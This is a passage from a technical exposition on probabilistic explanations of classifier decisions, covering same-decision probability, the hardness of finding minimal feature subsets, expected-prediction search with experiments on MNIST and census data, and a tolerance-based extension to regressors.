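For the all-positive instance with δ = 1, the result depends on the order in which we drop features. Dropping A first leaves B and C, which is minimal but not the smallest subset, while dropping B and C first leaves only A.

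With a target below 1, a larger subset can have a lower SDP, so we have to try the remaining features again after every successful drop. Take the mixed instance with δ = 0.75. B alone has an SDP of 0.769, but A and B together have only 0.437, so we can't drop C first. If we drop A first, B and C together score 1, and we can then drop either. But if we tried each feature only once, in the order B, C, A, we would keep B, keep C, drop A and stop with two features when one is enough.

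Even repeated attempts to find a small subset can fail. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* gives an example with three features, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The classifier outputs yes unless exactly two features are positive. In the instance being explained, all three are positive.

| Number of features fixed at positive | SDP |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 |
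| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 |

With δ = 0.625, dropping any one feature lowers the SDP to 0.5, so the method returns all three features. But the empty subset also reaches the target, which makes it the only minimal subset, while the full instance is just locally minimal.

### When this shortcut is enough

At δ = 1, this cannot happen. If a subset forces the decision, so does every subset that contains it. So if we could drop several features and keep the guarantee, we could also drop just one of them. Dropping features one at a time therefore always finds a logical sufficient reason, and one attempt per feature is enough.

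Below δ = 1, the shortcut still finds a minimal subset if the classifier is *monotone*, meaning that changing a feature from negative to positive never changes a yes to a no, and the features are independent. To see why, suppose that a yes has a sufficient subset S, and that a smaller subset S′ inside it is also sufficient. There are two cases:

- If S contains a negative feature that S′ lacks, we can drop that feature from S. Its free value can only be the same or more favourable, so the SDP does not fall.
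- If all the extra features in S are positive, we can add all but one of them to S′. Each is at its more favourable value, so again the SDP does not fall.

Either way, we get a sufficient subset with one fewer feature than S, so S was not locally minimal. The same argument explains the earlier result for linear models, where each feature pushes the decision in a fixed direction. The three-feature classifier is monotone too, and none of its instances leads to a dead end.

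For other classifiers, the evidence is mostly experimental. Izza and colleagues found that locally minimal subsets were minimal in most of their tests. They also show that finding a locally minimal subset takes polynomial time for decision trees, where we can compute the SDP path by path. For naive Bayes classifiers it takes *pseudo-polynomial* time, meaning the time also grows with the size of the numbers involved, as it does for the table of running totals. However, a minimal subset may still be much larger than the smallest possible one.

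### Why the search is hard even for decision trees

Since the SDP of a subset is easy to compute for a decision tree, any difficulty must come from the search. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* assumes that all features are independent fair coins and proves two results. Both hold unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm:

- For every fixed δ above 0 and up to 1, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest subset.
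- No polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal subset for every tree, instance and δ.

The second result is more surprising, because finding a minimal subset is easy at δ = 1. The proof starts from an NP-hard problem about a list of logical conditions and a setting of their variables. The problem is to decide whether some of the variables can be set at random instead without lowering the expected number of conditions that hold. For any such list, one can build a decision tree whose SDP equals the expected share of conditions that hold. The paper leaves open whether finding a minimal subset is also hard for each fixed δ below 1.

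Accepting a larger subset does not solve the problem. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* restates a 2023 theorem by Kozachinskiy on decision trees with d features. It implies that any polynomial-time algorithm will sometimes return explanations larger than necessary by a factor of about d^(1−α), for any α above 0, even if the SDP may miss the target slightly. (This assumes that no algorithm solves general logical formulas in only slightly more than polynomial time.)

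The search is easier when the parts of the tree interact little. If, for every node, the tree tests at most a fixed number of features both below that node and elsewhere, an algorithm can work up from the leaves to find a smallest subset in polynomial time. For other trees, one can translate the search into a logical formula and give it to a general-purpose solver, which worked on practical examples despite the worst-case results.

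### Boolean circuits and neural networks

For more general classifiers, both the search and the computation of each SDP are hard. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study Boolean circuits, which neural networks can simulate. They ask whether a decision has a sufficient subset of at most k features, again treating the features as independent fair coins. This problem is NP^PP-complete for every δ that is at least 1/2 and below 1. The NP part comes from choosing a subset and the PP part from counting its completions. They exclude δ = 1 because a single counterexample then shows that a subset is insufficient, without any counting.

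Their proof starts from a known NP^PP-complete problem. Given a logical formula, can we set its first k variables so that most settings of the others make it true? An explanation offers less freedom, since we can choose which features to fix but not their values. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore make two copies of each of the k variables. In the instance, the first copy is 0 and the second is 1, so fixing the first copy amounts to choosing 0 and fixing the second amounts to choosing 1. If the copies of any variable disagree, the circuit's output is a coin flip. The probability that the circuit outputs 1 is then

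$$\frac12+\left(p-\frac12\right)q,$$

where q is the probability that all the copies agree and p is the probability that the formula is true when they do. If q is above 0, the result is above 1/2 exactly when p is. The rest of the proof restricts the subset to k features and moves the cut-off from 1/2 to δ.

We can estimate the SDP by sampling completions instead of counting them all. If we only need to tell an SDP of at least δ from one below δ − 0.1, 220 random completions give the right answer at least two times in three. But finding a small subset is still hard, even if the algorithm may miss the target δ by a fixed margin. For every α between 0 and 1, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest possible subset size, unless P = NP. Returning all d features is already within a factor of d, so no efficient algorithm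 can guarantee a much better result.

The circuit in this proof outputs yes if a given formula is true or if every feature in a long list is positive. All features are positive in the instance. Each variable of the formula is 1 only if every feature in a group is positive, so the variable is 1 if we fix the group and almost certainly 0 if we leave the group free. We can reach the target by fixing a moderate number of features if the formula has a solution, but otherwise we have to fix nearly all of the long list. An algorithm that came reasonably close to the size of the smallest subset could therefore decide whether the formula has a solution.

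These are worst-case results about circuits designed to be difficult. They rule out a fast method with a guarantee for every classifier, but ordinary models may be easier. On the census data, pairs of features had an average SDP of 0.95, and checking every pair takes little computation.

### Linear models

A linear model adds up the weights of the positive features and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* scores each feature by how far the total would move towards the opposite decision if that feature changed. If the decision is yes, a positive feature's score is its weight, and a negative feature's score is minus its weight. If the decision is no, the signs are reversed. If the features are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, fixing them in descending order of score never lowers the SDP, and the first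 subset whose SDP reaches δ is as small as any that does.

In an example from the paper, five features have weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, and the threshold is 5. Features 1, 4 and 5 are positive in the instance, so the total is 6 and the decision is yes. The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1.

| Fixed features | Score of the last one added | SDP |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 0.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 0.875 |
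| 1, 3 and 4 | 2 | 1 |

With a target of 0.8, features 1 and 3 are a smallest subset. The next-best pair, features 1 and 4, has an SDP of only 0.625.

An example with two features, scoring 5 and 3, shows why this order works. If we can fix only one, the other keeps its value or changes with equal probability. A change lowers the total score by 3 if we fixed the first feature, and by 5 if we fixed the second. Fixing the feature with the higher score therefore never leads to a larger loss, whether or not the other feature changes.

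The argument fails if some features change more often than others. Suppose the total is 2 above the threshold. The feature with score 5 changes 1% of the time, and the feature with score 3 changes half the time. Fixing the first gives an SDP of 0.5, but fixing the second gives 0.99. The paper leaves open whether an efficient method exists for independent features with unequal probabilities.

Even with the right order, we need to know where to stop, and computing the SDP of a linear model exactly is hard. The paper avoids this by relaxing δ. Its algorithm picks a random target δ* between δ − ε and δ + ε, then estimates SDPs by sampling and uses binary search to find where the ordered list first reaches δ*. Sampling is likely to mislead only if one of the tested SDPs is very close to the target, and a random target is seldom that close. With probability at least 1 − γ, the algorithm returns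 a smallest subset for δ*, in a time that grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2\gamma^2}.$$

A lender that must not fall below δ can aim for the range from δ to δ + ε instead. In practice, the guarantee still takes a lot of computation. For d = 500, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the published formula requires more than 100 million samples at each step of the binary search.

A small change in δ can also greatly change the size of the smallest subset. Suppose one feature has weight 1,000, 999 others have weight 1, and the threshold is 1,250. If every feature is positive, guaranteeing the prediction takes 251 features, but the first feature alone has an SDP above 0.999999. More generally, for any δ below 1 and any increase in that target, the smallest subset for some linear models becomes larger by a factor that grows almost as fast as √d. Lowering δ slightly may therefore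 give a much shorter explanation, but the size found for one target is a poor guide to the size needed for another.

### Explaining a classifier as a whole

The search becomes easier if we average the SDP over all instances, because this average never falls when we add a feature. The averaged SDP of a subset is the probability that two random inputs get the same decision if they agree on the fixed features. With δ = 0.8, we can drop C from the three-feature classifier, which leaves an average of 0.899, and then B, which leaves 0.850. Dropping A would lower the average to 0.503, so A is a minimal subset.

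Bassan and colleagues treat this as one of four versions of the same problem, which is to find a small subset whose value v reaches δ. The explanation can be sufficient or contrastive, and either local (for one instance) or global (averaged over instances). For a sufficient explanation, v is the SDP, and for a contrastive one it is the probability that the decision changes.

They prove the following four theorems. The negative results assume P ≠ NP. An *empirical* distribution is a finite dataset used in place of the true distribution, and |D| is the number of records in it.

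| Goal | Model and distribution | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient subset | Decision tree, with any distribution that allows the averaged SDP to be computed in polynomial time | Polynomial time | No polynomial-time algorithm, even with independent features |
| Minimal sufficient or contrastive subset | Neural network or tree ensemble, empirical distribution | Polynomial time | No polynomial-time algorithm |
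| Smallest contrastive subset | Neural network or tree ensemble, empirical distribution with independent features | Within a factor of O(ln r), which is at most O(ln \|D\|) | No bounded factor, even if \|D\| = 1 |
| Smallest sufficient subset | Neural network or tree ensemble, empirical distribution with independent features | Within a factor of O(1/(1 − c) + ln r) | No bounded factor, even if \|D\| = 1 |

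Here r is the value of the full set of features divided by the lowest value of any single feature. The *curvature* c compares what a feature adds when it comes last with what it adds when it comes first:

$$c=1-\min_i\frac{v(\text{all})-v(\text{all except }i)}{v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)}.$$

The algorithms for the global problems are simple. To find a minimal subset, we start with all the features and keep dropping the one whose removal lowers v least, until removing any other feature would take v below δ. To find an approximately smallest subset, we start with no features and keep adding the one that raises v most.

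This second method works because of how a feature's contribution changes as the subset grows. If the features are independent, a feature adds less to the global contrastive value the more features are already in the subset, so early choices capture much of the available gain. For the global sufficient value, a feature adds more the later it is added. A feature that looks useless at first may prove valuable, which is why the last guarantee has an extra term. Local values follow neither pattern, even if all inputs are equally likely.

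The second theorem is the most useful in practice because it applies to any dataset and needs only the model's outputs. The last two assume that the features are independent within the dataset, which is rarely true of real data.

A global subset can also miss the target in a single instance. Feature A alone reaches the target for the three-feature classifier as a whole, but its SDP in the mixed instance is only 0.163. There is also usually more than one global minimal subset. At δ = 1 there is exactly one, but Bassan and colleagues show that for lower targets, some classifiers with n features have on the order of 2^n/√n of them.

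### Weighted sums in place of subsets

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) keep the limit on the number of features but explain a prediction with a weighted sum. In one of their examples, a model sets a customer's loan rate at 8%. The explanation is that a low debt ratio lowered the rate by 3 points and a short credit history raised it by 11. A subset would include the same two features without showing that they have opposite effects on the rate.

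Each feature takes the value +1 or −1, and the model's output f(x) lies between −1 and +1. An explanation is a list of weights w, of which at most k are nonzero. Their weighted sum must equal the model's output for the instance, so w·x = f(x). The *relevance error* measures how much the output varies among inputs z with the same weighted sum:

$$R(w)=\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac14\big(f(z)-f(x)\big)^2\;\middle|\;w\cdot z=w\cdot x\right].$$

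For a classifier that outputs +1 or −1, this is the probability that the decision changes. If every feature in the explanation contributes equally to the sum, only inputs that match the instance on all of them have the same sum, and the relevance error is 1 minus the SDP. Otherwise, differences can cancel. For example, if two features have equal weights and the values +1 and −1, an input with the values −1 and +1 has the same sum. The error then also averages over inputs that share neither value with the instance, so the explanation does not mean "most inputs with these two values".

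Weighted sums do not make the exact problem easier. Koriche and colleagues' first theorem shows this for neural networks with ReLU activation. For every fixed τ between 0 and 1, it is NP^PP-hard to decide whether an explanation with at most k nonzero weights has a relevance error of at most 1 − τ.

They therefore minimise the *fidelity error* F(w), the average of (w·z − f(z))²/4 over all inputs near the instance, which is easy to estimate by sampling. To draw these inputs, they keep each feature at its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), independently of the others. A larger σ keeps the inputs closer to the instance. The two errors are related by

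$$R(w)\le(1+e^{-\sigma})^k\,F(w).$$

This is because w·z equals f(x) for inputs with the same weighted sum as the instance, so both errors measure the same thing on those inputs. These inputs have a total probability of at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k), and their contribution to the fidelity error cannot exceed the total. With k = 5, the factor (1 + e^(−σ))^k is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3.

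The second theorem accounts for sampling. Let F̂(w) be the fidelity error on m random inputs, B ≥ 1 a limit on the sum of the absolute weights, and η the acceptable probability of failure. The sample is large enough when

$$m\ge\left(4\ln(2d)+\tfrac14\ln\frac{2}{\eta}\right)\frac{(B+1)^4}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Every explanation within these limits then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − η for all of them together,

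$$R(w)\le(1+e^{-\sigma})^k\big(\hat F(w)+\varepsilon\big).$$

An exact solver can search for the weights with the lowest F̂, but this may take exponential time. The third theorem concerns a faster method that repeatedly improves the weights and keeps only the k best. Let F̂* be the lowest sampled error of any valid explanation with weights between −1 and 1. With enough samples and iterations, the faster method's result satisfies, with probability at least 1 − η,

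$$R(w)\le(1+e^{-\sigma})^k\Big(\big(1+81k\cosh^2(\sigma/2)\big)\hat F^{*}+\varepsilon\Big).$$

This bound is too loose to be useful in most cases. With k = 5 and σ = 1, it multiplies F̂* by about 2,500. The relevance error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if F̂* is below about 0.0004. The average errors on all 16 datasets in the experiments were higher than that.

In practice, the faster method did much better than its guarantee. Koriche and colleagues explained neural network predictions on ten instances from each dataset, with k = 5 and σ = 1. The faster method and the exact solver had nearly the same fidelity error. Within its two-minute limit, the exact solver proved its answer optimal for every instance with up to 69 features, but for only 2 of the 60 instances with 149 or more features. The faster method never took more than 0.15 seconds.

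LIME had a higher relevance error than the exact solver on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. On credit approvals, its error was 0.043, compared with 0.007 for the solver. LIME often had a lower fidelity error, but its weighted sum did not match the model's output for the instance in any of the 160 cases. The comparison somewhat favours the new methods because LIME is not designed to achieve a low relevance error. It also leaves out methods that return subsets, such as Anchors, so it remains unclear whether five weights explain a decision better than a well-chosen subset of five features.

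## Using the average prediction instead

The three-feature classifier outputs yes for both the all-positive and mixed instances, but with probabilities of 0.978 and 0.547. The SDP treats the two outputs alike because it depends only on which side of the threshold they fall. Wang and colleagues object that this loses information people often need. A doctor, for example, cares more about the probability that a patient has cancer than about a yes or no.

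Their alternative is the *expected prediction* (EP), the model's average output when the fixed features are known and the free features vary. If f is the model's output, such as the probability of the yes class, then

$$\mathrm{EP}(S)=\sum_{m} f(x_S,m)\;P(m\mid x_S).$$

This is the SDP formula with the output in place of the bracket that equals 1 or 0. If we fix B at positive, there are four completions.

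| A | C | Probability given a positive B | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 0.401 | 0.978 | yes |
| + | − | 0.189 | 0.889 | yes |
| − | + | 0.179 | 0.547 | yes |
| − | − | 0.231 | 0.182 | no |

The SDP is 0.769, the sum of the third column over the first three rows. The EP is 0.7, the average of the fourth column weighted by the third.

The network also gives the yes class a probability of 0.7 when we know only that B is positive. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (Khosravi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) proposed the EP as a way to classify inputs with missing features, and showed that it equals this posterior probability whenever the classifier and the distribution come from the same joint distribution. The EP is therefore just the posterior in the original setting of the SDP, but a new quantity when the classifier is separate.

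The SDP is the average prediction of a model that outputs 1 for the original decision and 0 for any other. We can approximate this model by making the classifier more confident, which we do by multiplying its log-odds before converting them to probabilities. With a multiplier of 10, the EP of a positive B rises from 0.7 to 0.746, and with larger multipliers it approaches 0.769. Khosravi and colleagues use this link to prove that computing the EP can be hard. A naive Bayes classifier with multiplied log-odds is a *logistic regression*, a model that converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. A fast method for computing the EP of every logistic regression under a naive Bayes distribution would therefore also compute the SDP of a naive Bayes classifier, which is an NP-hard problem.

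### Which averages are easy to compute

The EP has one computational advantage over the SDP because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. For a linear model with independent features, we can compute the EP by replacing each free feature with its mean and running the model once.

Decision trees are almost as easy. Khosravi, Vergari and colleagues (2020), in *Handling Missing Data in Decision Trees*, multiply the value at the end of each path by the probability that an input has the fixed values and follows that path:

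$$\mathrm{EP}(S)=\frac{1}{P(x_S)}\sum_{\text{paths }\ell}\theta_\ell\;P(\text{path }\ell,\,x_S).$$

Here θ_ℓ is the value at the end of path ℓ. The method works with any distribution for which we can quickly compute the probability of a partial input, such as a probabilistic circuit. If a model sums the values of several trees, we can average each tree's value separately and add the results.

This doesn't work for the SDP because whether the total reaches the threshold depends on all the trees together. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) gives a method for averaging the output of k trees when the features are independent, which goes through every combination of one path from each tree. For a yes/no output, the average is the probability of a yes. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model had 297 paths across six trees. Computing its average score takes 297 terms,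 but there are up to about 15 billion combinations of one path from each tree.

Research on SHAP provides further results, because SHAP uses the EP as the worth of a group of features. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that if the features are independent, computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, find that SHAP is easy in this case for tree ensembles that add up numerical values, but hard for ensembles that output a class. (The equivalence needs independence. Under a naive Bayes distribution, the EP of a decision tree is easy to compute, but its SHAP scores, which combine the EPs of all subsets, are not.)

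The table below gives the main cases. "Hard" means at least NP-hard.

| Model | Distribution | Exact EP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Independent features | Easy |
| Class probability from a probabilistic circuit | The same circuit | Easy |
| Decision tree, or a sum of trees | Probabilistic circuit | Easy |
| Tree ensemble that outputs a class | Independent features | Hard |
| Logistic regression | Independent features | Hard |
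| Logistic regression | Naive Bayes network with the same outputs | Easy |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | Independent features | Hard |

For any logistic regression, infinitely many naive Bayes networks give the same output on every complete input. They differ in the probability they assign to each input, so they can give different EPs for the same fixed features. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* chooses the one that fits the data best.

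*On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (Khosravi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) adds a more flexible pairing of model and distribution, in which both are circuits. The average prediction is easy to compute if the two circuits split the features into groups in the same way, and hard in general if they do not. It also becomes hard if the model converts its output from log-odds to a probability.

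That last step affects many popular classifiers, including the tree ensembles in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which add up log-odds. For these we can compute the average log-odds exactly but not the average probability. A common shortcut is to convert the average log-odds to a probability, but the result can be far off. For a positive B, the average log-odds are 2.30 in base 2, which convert to a probability of 0.83, while the true EP is 0.70.

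### A lower bound on the SDP

A high EP guarantees a certain SDP. Suppose the decision is yes, and let U be the highest output that any completion can produce. The argument that gave the floor for the original SDP works here too, with U in place of 1:

$$\mathrm{EP}\le U\cdot\mathrm{SDP}+T\,(1-\mathrm{SDP}),$$

and rearranging gives Wang and colleagues' bound:

$$\mathrm{SDP}\ge\frac{\mathrm{EP}-T}{U-T}.$$

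A lower U gives a higher bound. If the decision is no, the same argument with the lowest possible output L gives the bound (T − EP)/(T − L).

| Fixed features | EP | U | Lower bound | SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.978 | 0 | 0.540 |
| B positive | 0.700 | 0.978 | 0.42 | 0.769 |
| B and C positive | 0.845 | 0.978 | 0.72 | 1 |
| A positive | 0.889 | 0.978 | 0.81 | 1 |
| A negative, B positive | 0.341 | 0.547 | negative | 0.437 |

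The bound is useless when the EP is at or below the threshold, as in the first and last rows. It is also weak when the outputs are always above the threshold but close to it. If T = 0.5, every completion had an output of 0.55, and we knew only that outputs cannot exceed 1 (U = 1), the bound would be 0.1, although the SDP would be 1. With the same T and U, the EP has to reach 0.975 before the bound guarantees an SDP of 0.95.

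No better bound is possible from EP, T and U alone. If every completion has an output of either U or just under T, the SDP is barely above the bound.

We can sometimes do better if we also know how much the outputs vary. Chen and colleagues note that the approximate method from 2012 relies on the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. Applied to the outputs here, with variance σ² and an EP above T, the inequality gives

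$$\mathrm{SDP}\ge\frac{(\mathrm{EP}-T)^2}{\sigma^2+(\mathrm{EP}-T)^2}.$$

For a positive A, this raises the bound from 0.81 to 0.91, because the outputs are close together. For a positive B, the outputs are more spread out and this bound is only 0.28, so the first bound is better. The variance is also easy to compute for decision trees and for matching pairs of circuits.

The same reasoning applies to log-odds, with the threshold and U converted. For a positive A, the first bound is 0.69 instead of 0.81. Log-odds have no natural upper limit, so a few very confident completions can dominate the average. If the log-odds are 10 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise, their average is 2.3, but the decision is yes only 30% of the time.

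### Searching for a high average

Wang and colleagues look for the subset with the highest EP among those with at most k features, breaking ties by likelihood. (For a no, they look for the lowest EP.)

They use *beam search*, which builds subsets one feature at a time and keeps only the b best subsets of each size:

1. Start with the empty subset.
2. Extend each subset kept so far by every feature it lacks.
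3. Compute the EP and likelihood of each extended subset, and keep the b best.
4. Repeat until the subsets have k features, then return the best subset found at any size.

With n features, this takes at most nkb computations of the EP. For an image of 784 pixels, with k = 30 and b = 5, that is 117,600. The search can miss features that are useful only together, as can choosing one observation at a time.

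For the mixed instance with b = 1 and k = 3, the search can start with B or C, which tie at 0.7. If it picks B, it then adds C, which raises the EP to 0.845. Adding the negative A would lower it to 0.547, so the search returns B and C.

This answer is a logical sufficient reason, but its EP is much higher than 0.547, the output it is meant to explain. Like a high SDP, a high EP can come from leaving out evidence against the decision, and here it makes the classifier look more confident than it was.

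The earlier paper *What to Expect of Classifiers?* deals with this problem by keeping the contrary evidence. Its method first removes each feature in turn and checks whether the average moves towards or away from the decision. In the mixed instance, removing A raises the average, so A is an *opposing* feature, while B and C are *supporting* features. The method then fixes all the opposing features and finds the fewest supporting features that still put the average on the same side of 0.5 as the decision. With A negative, adding only B gives an average of 0.341, so the explanation needs both B and C. Without A, B alone would have been enough, since its EP is 0.7.

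Unlike a target for the SDP, the limit k also does not indicate when a subset has enough features. For the all-positive instance, A alone guarantees the decision, but adding B raises the EP from 0.889 to 0.949. With k = 2, the search therefore returns two features when one is enough. One could instead set a target for the EP and look for the smallest subset that reaches it, but Wang and colleagues point out that a good target is not always easy to choose.

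### Handwritten digits

To compare their method with Anchors, Wang and colleagues trained a tree ensemble to tell 3s from 5s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, with every pixel turned black or white. The ensemble classified 98.6% of test images correctly. They learned the data distribution with a probabilistic circuit and explained the predictions for 50 random test images.

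They ran Anchors with a target precision of 0.95. For each image, they then ran their own search with the same number of pixels that Anchors had used, and also with limits of 10, 20 and 30 pixels. The search ranked subsets by average log-odds, which can be computed exactly for this classifier. They estimated each SDP from 10,000 completions drawn from the circuit.

| Explanation | Average log-odds (absolute value) | Mean SDP | Standard deviation of the SDP |
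|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| EP search, same size as Anchors | 1.57 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| EP search, 10 pixels | 3.11 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| EP search, 20 pixels | 3.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| EP search, 30 pixels | 3.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Anchors fell far short of 0.95, and the EP search did much better with the same number of pixels. But the final score used completions from the same circuit that guided the EP search, whereas Anchors measured precision on its own altered images. The experiment therefore mainly shows that precision on those images can be a poor guide to the SDP under a realistic distribution. It does not show how much of the gap comes from the search itself.

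Even the EP search reached an SDP of only 0.86 at the size Anchors had chosen, so part of the problem was that Anchors stopped too early. Ten of the 784 pixels were enough for 0.99. Going from 10 to 30 pixels barely raised the SDP, although the average log-odds kept rising.

The chosen pixels were mostly in the upper part of the image, where a 3 and a 5 differ. Some were black pixels in places where the other digit would have a white stroke. For misclassified images, the explanation sometimes looked like the wrong digit, which helps show what misled the classifier.

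The lower bound was less useful here because U was too high. Wang and colleagues computed U by adding up each tree's highest value compatible with the fixed pixels, even though the paths to those values might contradict one another. The bound came close to guaranteeing the decision only for some of the larger explanations, while sampling showed a high SDP for much smaller ones.

The EP search was faster than Anchors, which took 454 seconds per image on average. Using 16 processor threads, the EP search took 45 seconds for explanations of the same size and 347 seconds for 30-pixel explanations.

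### Census records

The second experiment is the earlier comparison with logical explanations on the *adult* census records, where the task is to use 11 features to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The single features and pairs in that comparison came from the EP search.

| Explanation | Mean number of features | Mean SDP |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | 4.30 | 1 |
| Anchors | 2.02 | 0.98 |
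| EP search, same size as Anchors | 2.17 | 0.97 |
| EP search, at most 1 feature | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EP search, at most 2 features | 2.00 | 0.95 |
| EP search, at most 3 features | 2.99 | 0.98 |
| EP search, at most 4 features | 3.96 | 0.99 |

Anchors did at least as well as the EP search on these records. One likely reason is that, for tables, Anchors copies the free features from real records, so its samples are more realistic than its altered images. Another is that the EP search does not aim for the highest SDP. The EP search's advantage on digits may therefore not carry over to ordinary tables with few features.

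The search also used an average of 3.96 features when the limit was four, although the fourth feature raised the mean SDP by only 0.01.

### A higher average with a lower SDP

The two measures can rank subsets in opposite orders. Suppose a lender approves a loan when a model's estimated probability of repayment is at least 0.5. The model uses two independent features. Half of applicants have a steady job, and 80% have no missed payments.

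| Steady job | No missed payments | Estimated probability of repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.99 | approve |
| yes | no | 0.45 | refuse |
| no | yes | 0.55 | approve |
| no | no | 0.10 | refuse |

An applicant with a steady job and no missed payments gets the loan. We can explain the approval with either fact alone:

- With the job fixed, the EP is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.882, and the SDP is 0.8.
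- With the payment record fixed, the EP is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.77, and the SDP is 1.

A search for the single feature with the highest EP would return the job, although the payment record guarantees approval and the job does not. The lower bound is also higher for the job (0.78) than for the payment record (0.55), so checking it would not expose the mistake.

The SDP gives the right answer if the applicant wants to know which fact was enough for approval. The EP is more relevant if the lender uses the estimated probability to set an interest rate, since applicants with a steady job have a higher estimate on average. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the EP is also the actual chance of repayment given the fixed feature. The SDP describes only what the model would decide, not the chance of repayment.

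When the decision is what matters, a practical compromise is to search with the EP and then estimate the SDP of the best few subsets by sampling. This would catch the mistake in the loan example if the search kept both features as candidates, but it cannot recover a subset the search discarded.

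## Extending the measure to continuous outputs

People often use a regressor's output, such as a house price or a delivery time, without turning it into a yes or no. To define SDP for a regressor, we have to say which outputs count as the same.

Exact equality is too strict. Consider a model with two features that are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

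$$f(X_1,X_2)=X_1+0.5\,X_2.$$

If we fix only X₁, the output repeats only when X₂ takes exactly its original value, which has probability 0. The same is true if we fix only X₂. Every subset except the full one would therefore score 0, and every explanation would list both features. Some regressors repeat their outputs, such as a single decision tree, which has at most one value per path, but predicted prices of 200,000 and 200,001 would still count as different under exact equality.

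Amoukou and Brunel therefore accept any output close enough to the original. They define the SDP of a regressor as

$$\mathrm{SDP}_S(y;x,t)=P\big((Y-y)^2\le t\;\big|\;X_S=x_S\big).$$

Here y is the output for the instance, Y is the output for a random input with the same fixed values, and t is the *tolerance*. The measure squares the difference between y and Y, so the largest acceptable difference is √t. If a predicted price may differ by at most 10,000, then t is 100 million. The target δ and the definitions of sufficient and minimal subsets stay the same.

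An output is acceptable when it lies between y − √t and y + √t. Let F_S(v | x_S) be the *conditional distribution function*, the probability that the output is at most v given the fixed features. Then

$$\mathrm{SDP}_S(y;x,t)=F_S(y+\sqrt t\mid x_S)-F_S(y-\sqrt t\mid x_S).$$

This form is convenient because it requires only the distribution of a single number, the output, and that distribution function gives the SDP at every tolerance. It assumes that the output varies continuously. If a tree can output exactly y − √t, the subtraction removes a case that the definition counts, so we must subtract only the probability of outputs strictly below y − √t.

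### Two instances of the same linear model

Suppose we accept a difference of up to 1, so √t = 1 and t = 1. The table compares the instance (0, 0), with an output of 0, and the instance (0, 3), with an output of 1.5.

| Fixed features | Average output at (0, 0) | SDP at (0, 0) | Average output at (0, 3) | SDP at (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.629 | 0 | 0.315 |
| X₁ | 0 | 0.954 | 0 | 0.159 |
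| X₂ | 0 | 0.683 | 1.5 | 0.683 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

At (0, 0), fixing X₁ leaves an output of 0.5·X₂, which is between −1 and 1 when X₂ is between −2 and 2. This has probability 0.954. Fixing X₂ instead leaves an output of X₁, which is between −1 and 1 with probability 0.683. With nothing fixed, the output has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and is between −1 and 1 with probability 0.629.

At (0, 3), the output has to stay between 0.5 and 2.5. With X₁ fixed at 0, X₂ now has to be between 1 and 5, which has probability only 0.159. With X₂ fixed at 3, the probability is still 0.683, because X₁ again has to stay within 1 of its original value.

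The coefficient of X₁ is twice that of X₂, so a ranking by coefficients would put X₁ first for both instances. But at (0, 3), X₁ is ordinary and X₂ is three standard deviations above average. Most inputs with a more typical X₂ get a much lower output. Fixing X₁ gives a lower SDP than fixing nothing, because it removes variation that could bring the output into the acceptable range. The SDP of a regressor, like that of a classifier, can therefore fall when we fix another feature.

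The average output can match the prediction even when the output is unstable. At (0, 0), with no features fixed, the average equals the prediction exactly because positive and negative differences cancel, yet 37% of outputs differ from the prediction by more than 1. If we looked for the smallest subset whose expected prediction matched the original, we would get the empty set, which explains nothing.

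### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance can change an explanation as much as the target δ can. With δ = 0.9, the smallest sufficient subsets in the linear model are as follows.

| Largest acceptable difference √t | Smallest subset at (0, 0) | Its SDP | Smallest subset at (0, 3) | Its SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | X₁ and X₂ | 1 | X₁ and X₂ | 1 |
| 1 | X₁ | 0.954 | X₁ and X₂ | 1 |
| 2 | none | 0.926 | X₂ | 0.954 |

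Raising the tolerance never lowers any subset's SDP, so an analyst can always get short explanations by accepting larger differences in the prediction. An explanation is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports the tolerance.

A fixed tolerance makes sense when the importance of a difference depends on its absolute size, as with a part that has to fit a machine. It is less suitable for house prices. A difference of 20,000 is 10% of the price of a 200,000 house but 1% of the price of a 2 million house, so explanations of expensive houses would tend to need more features just because their prices are larger numbers.

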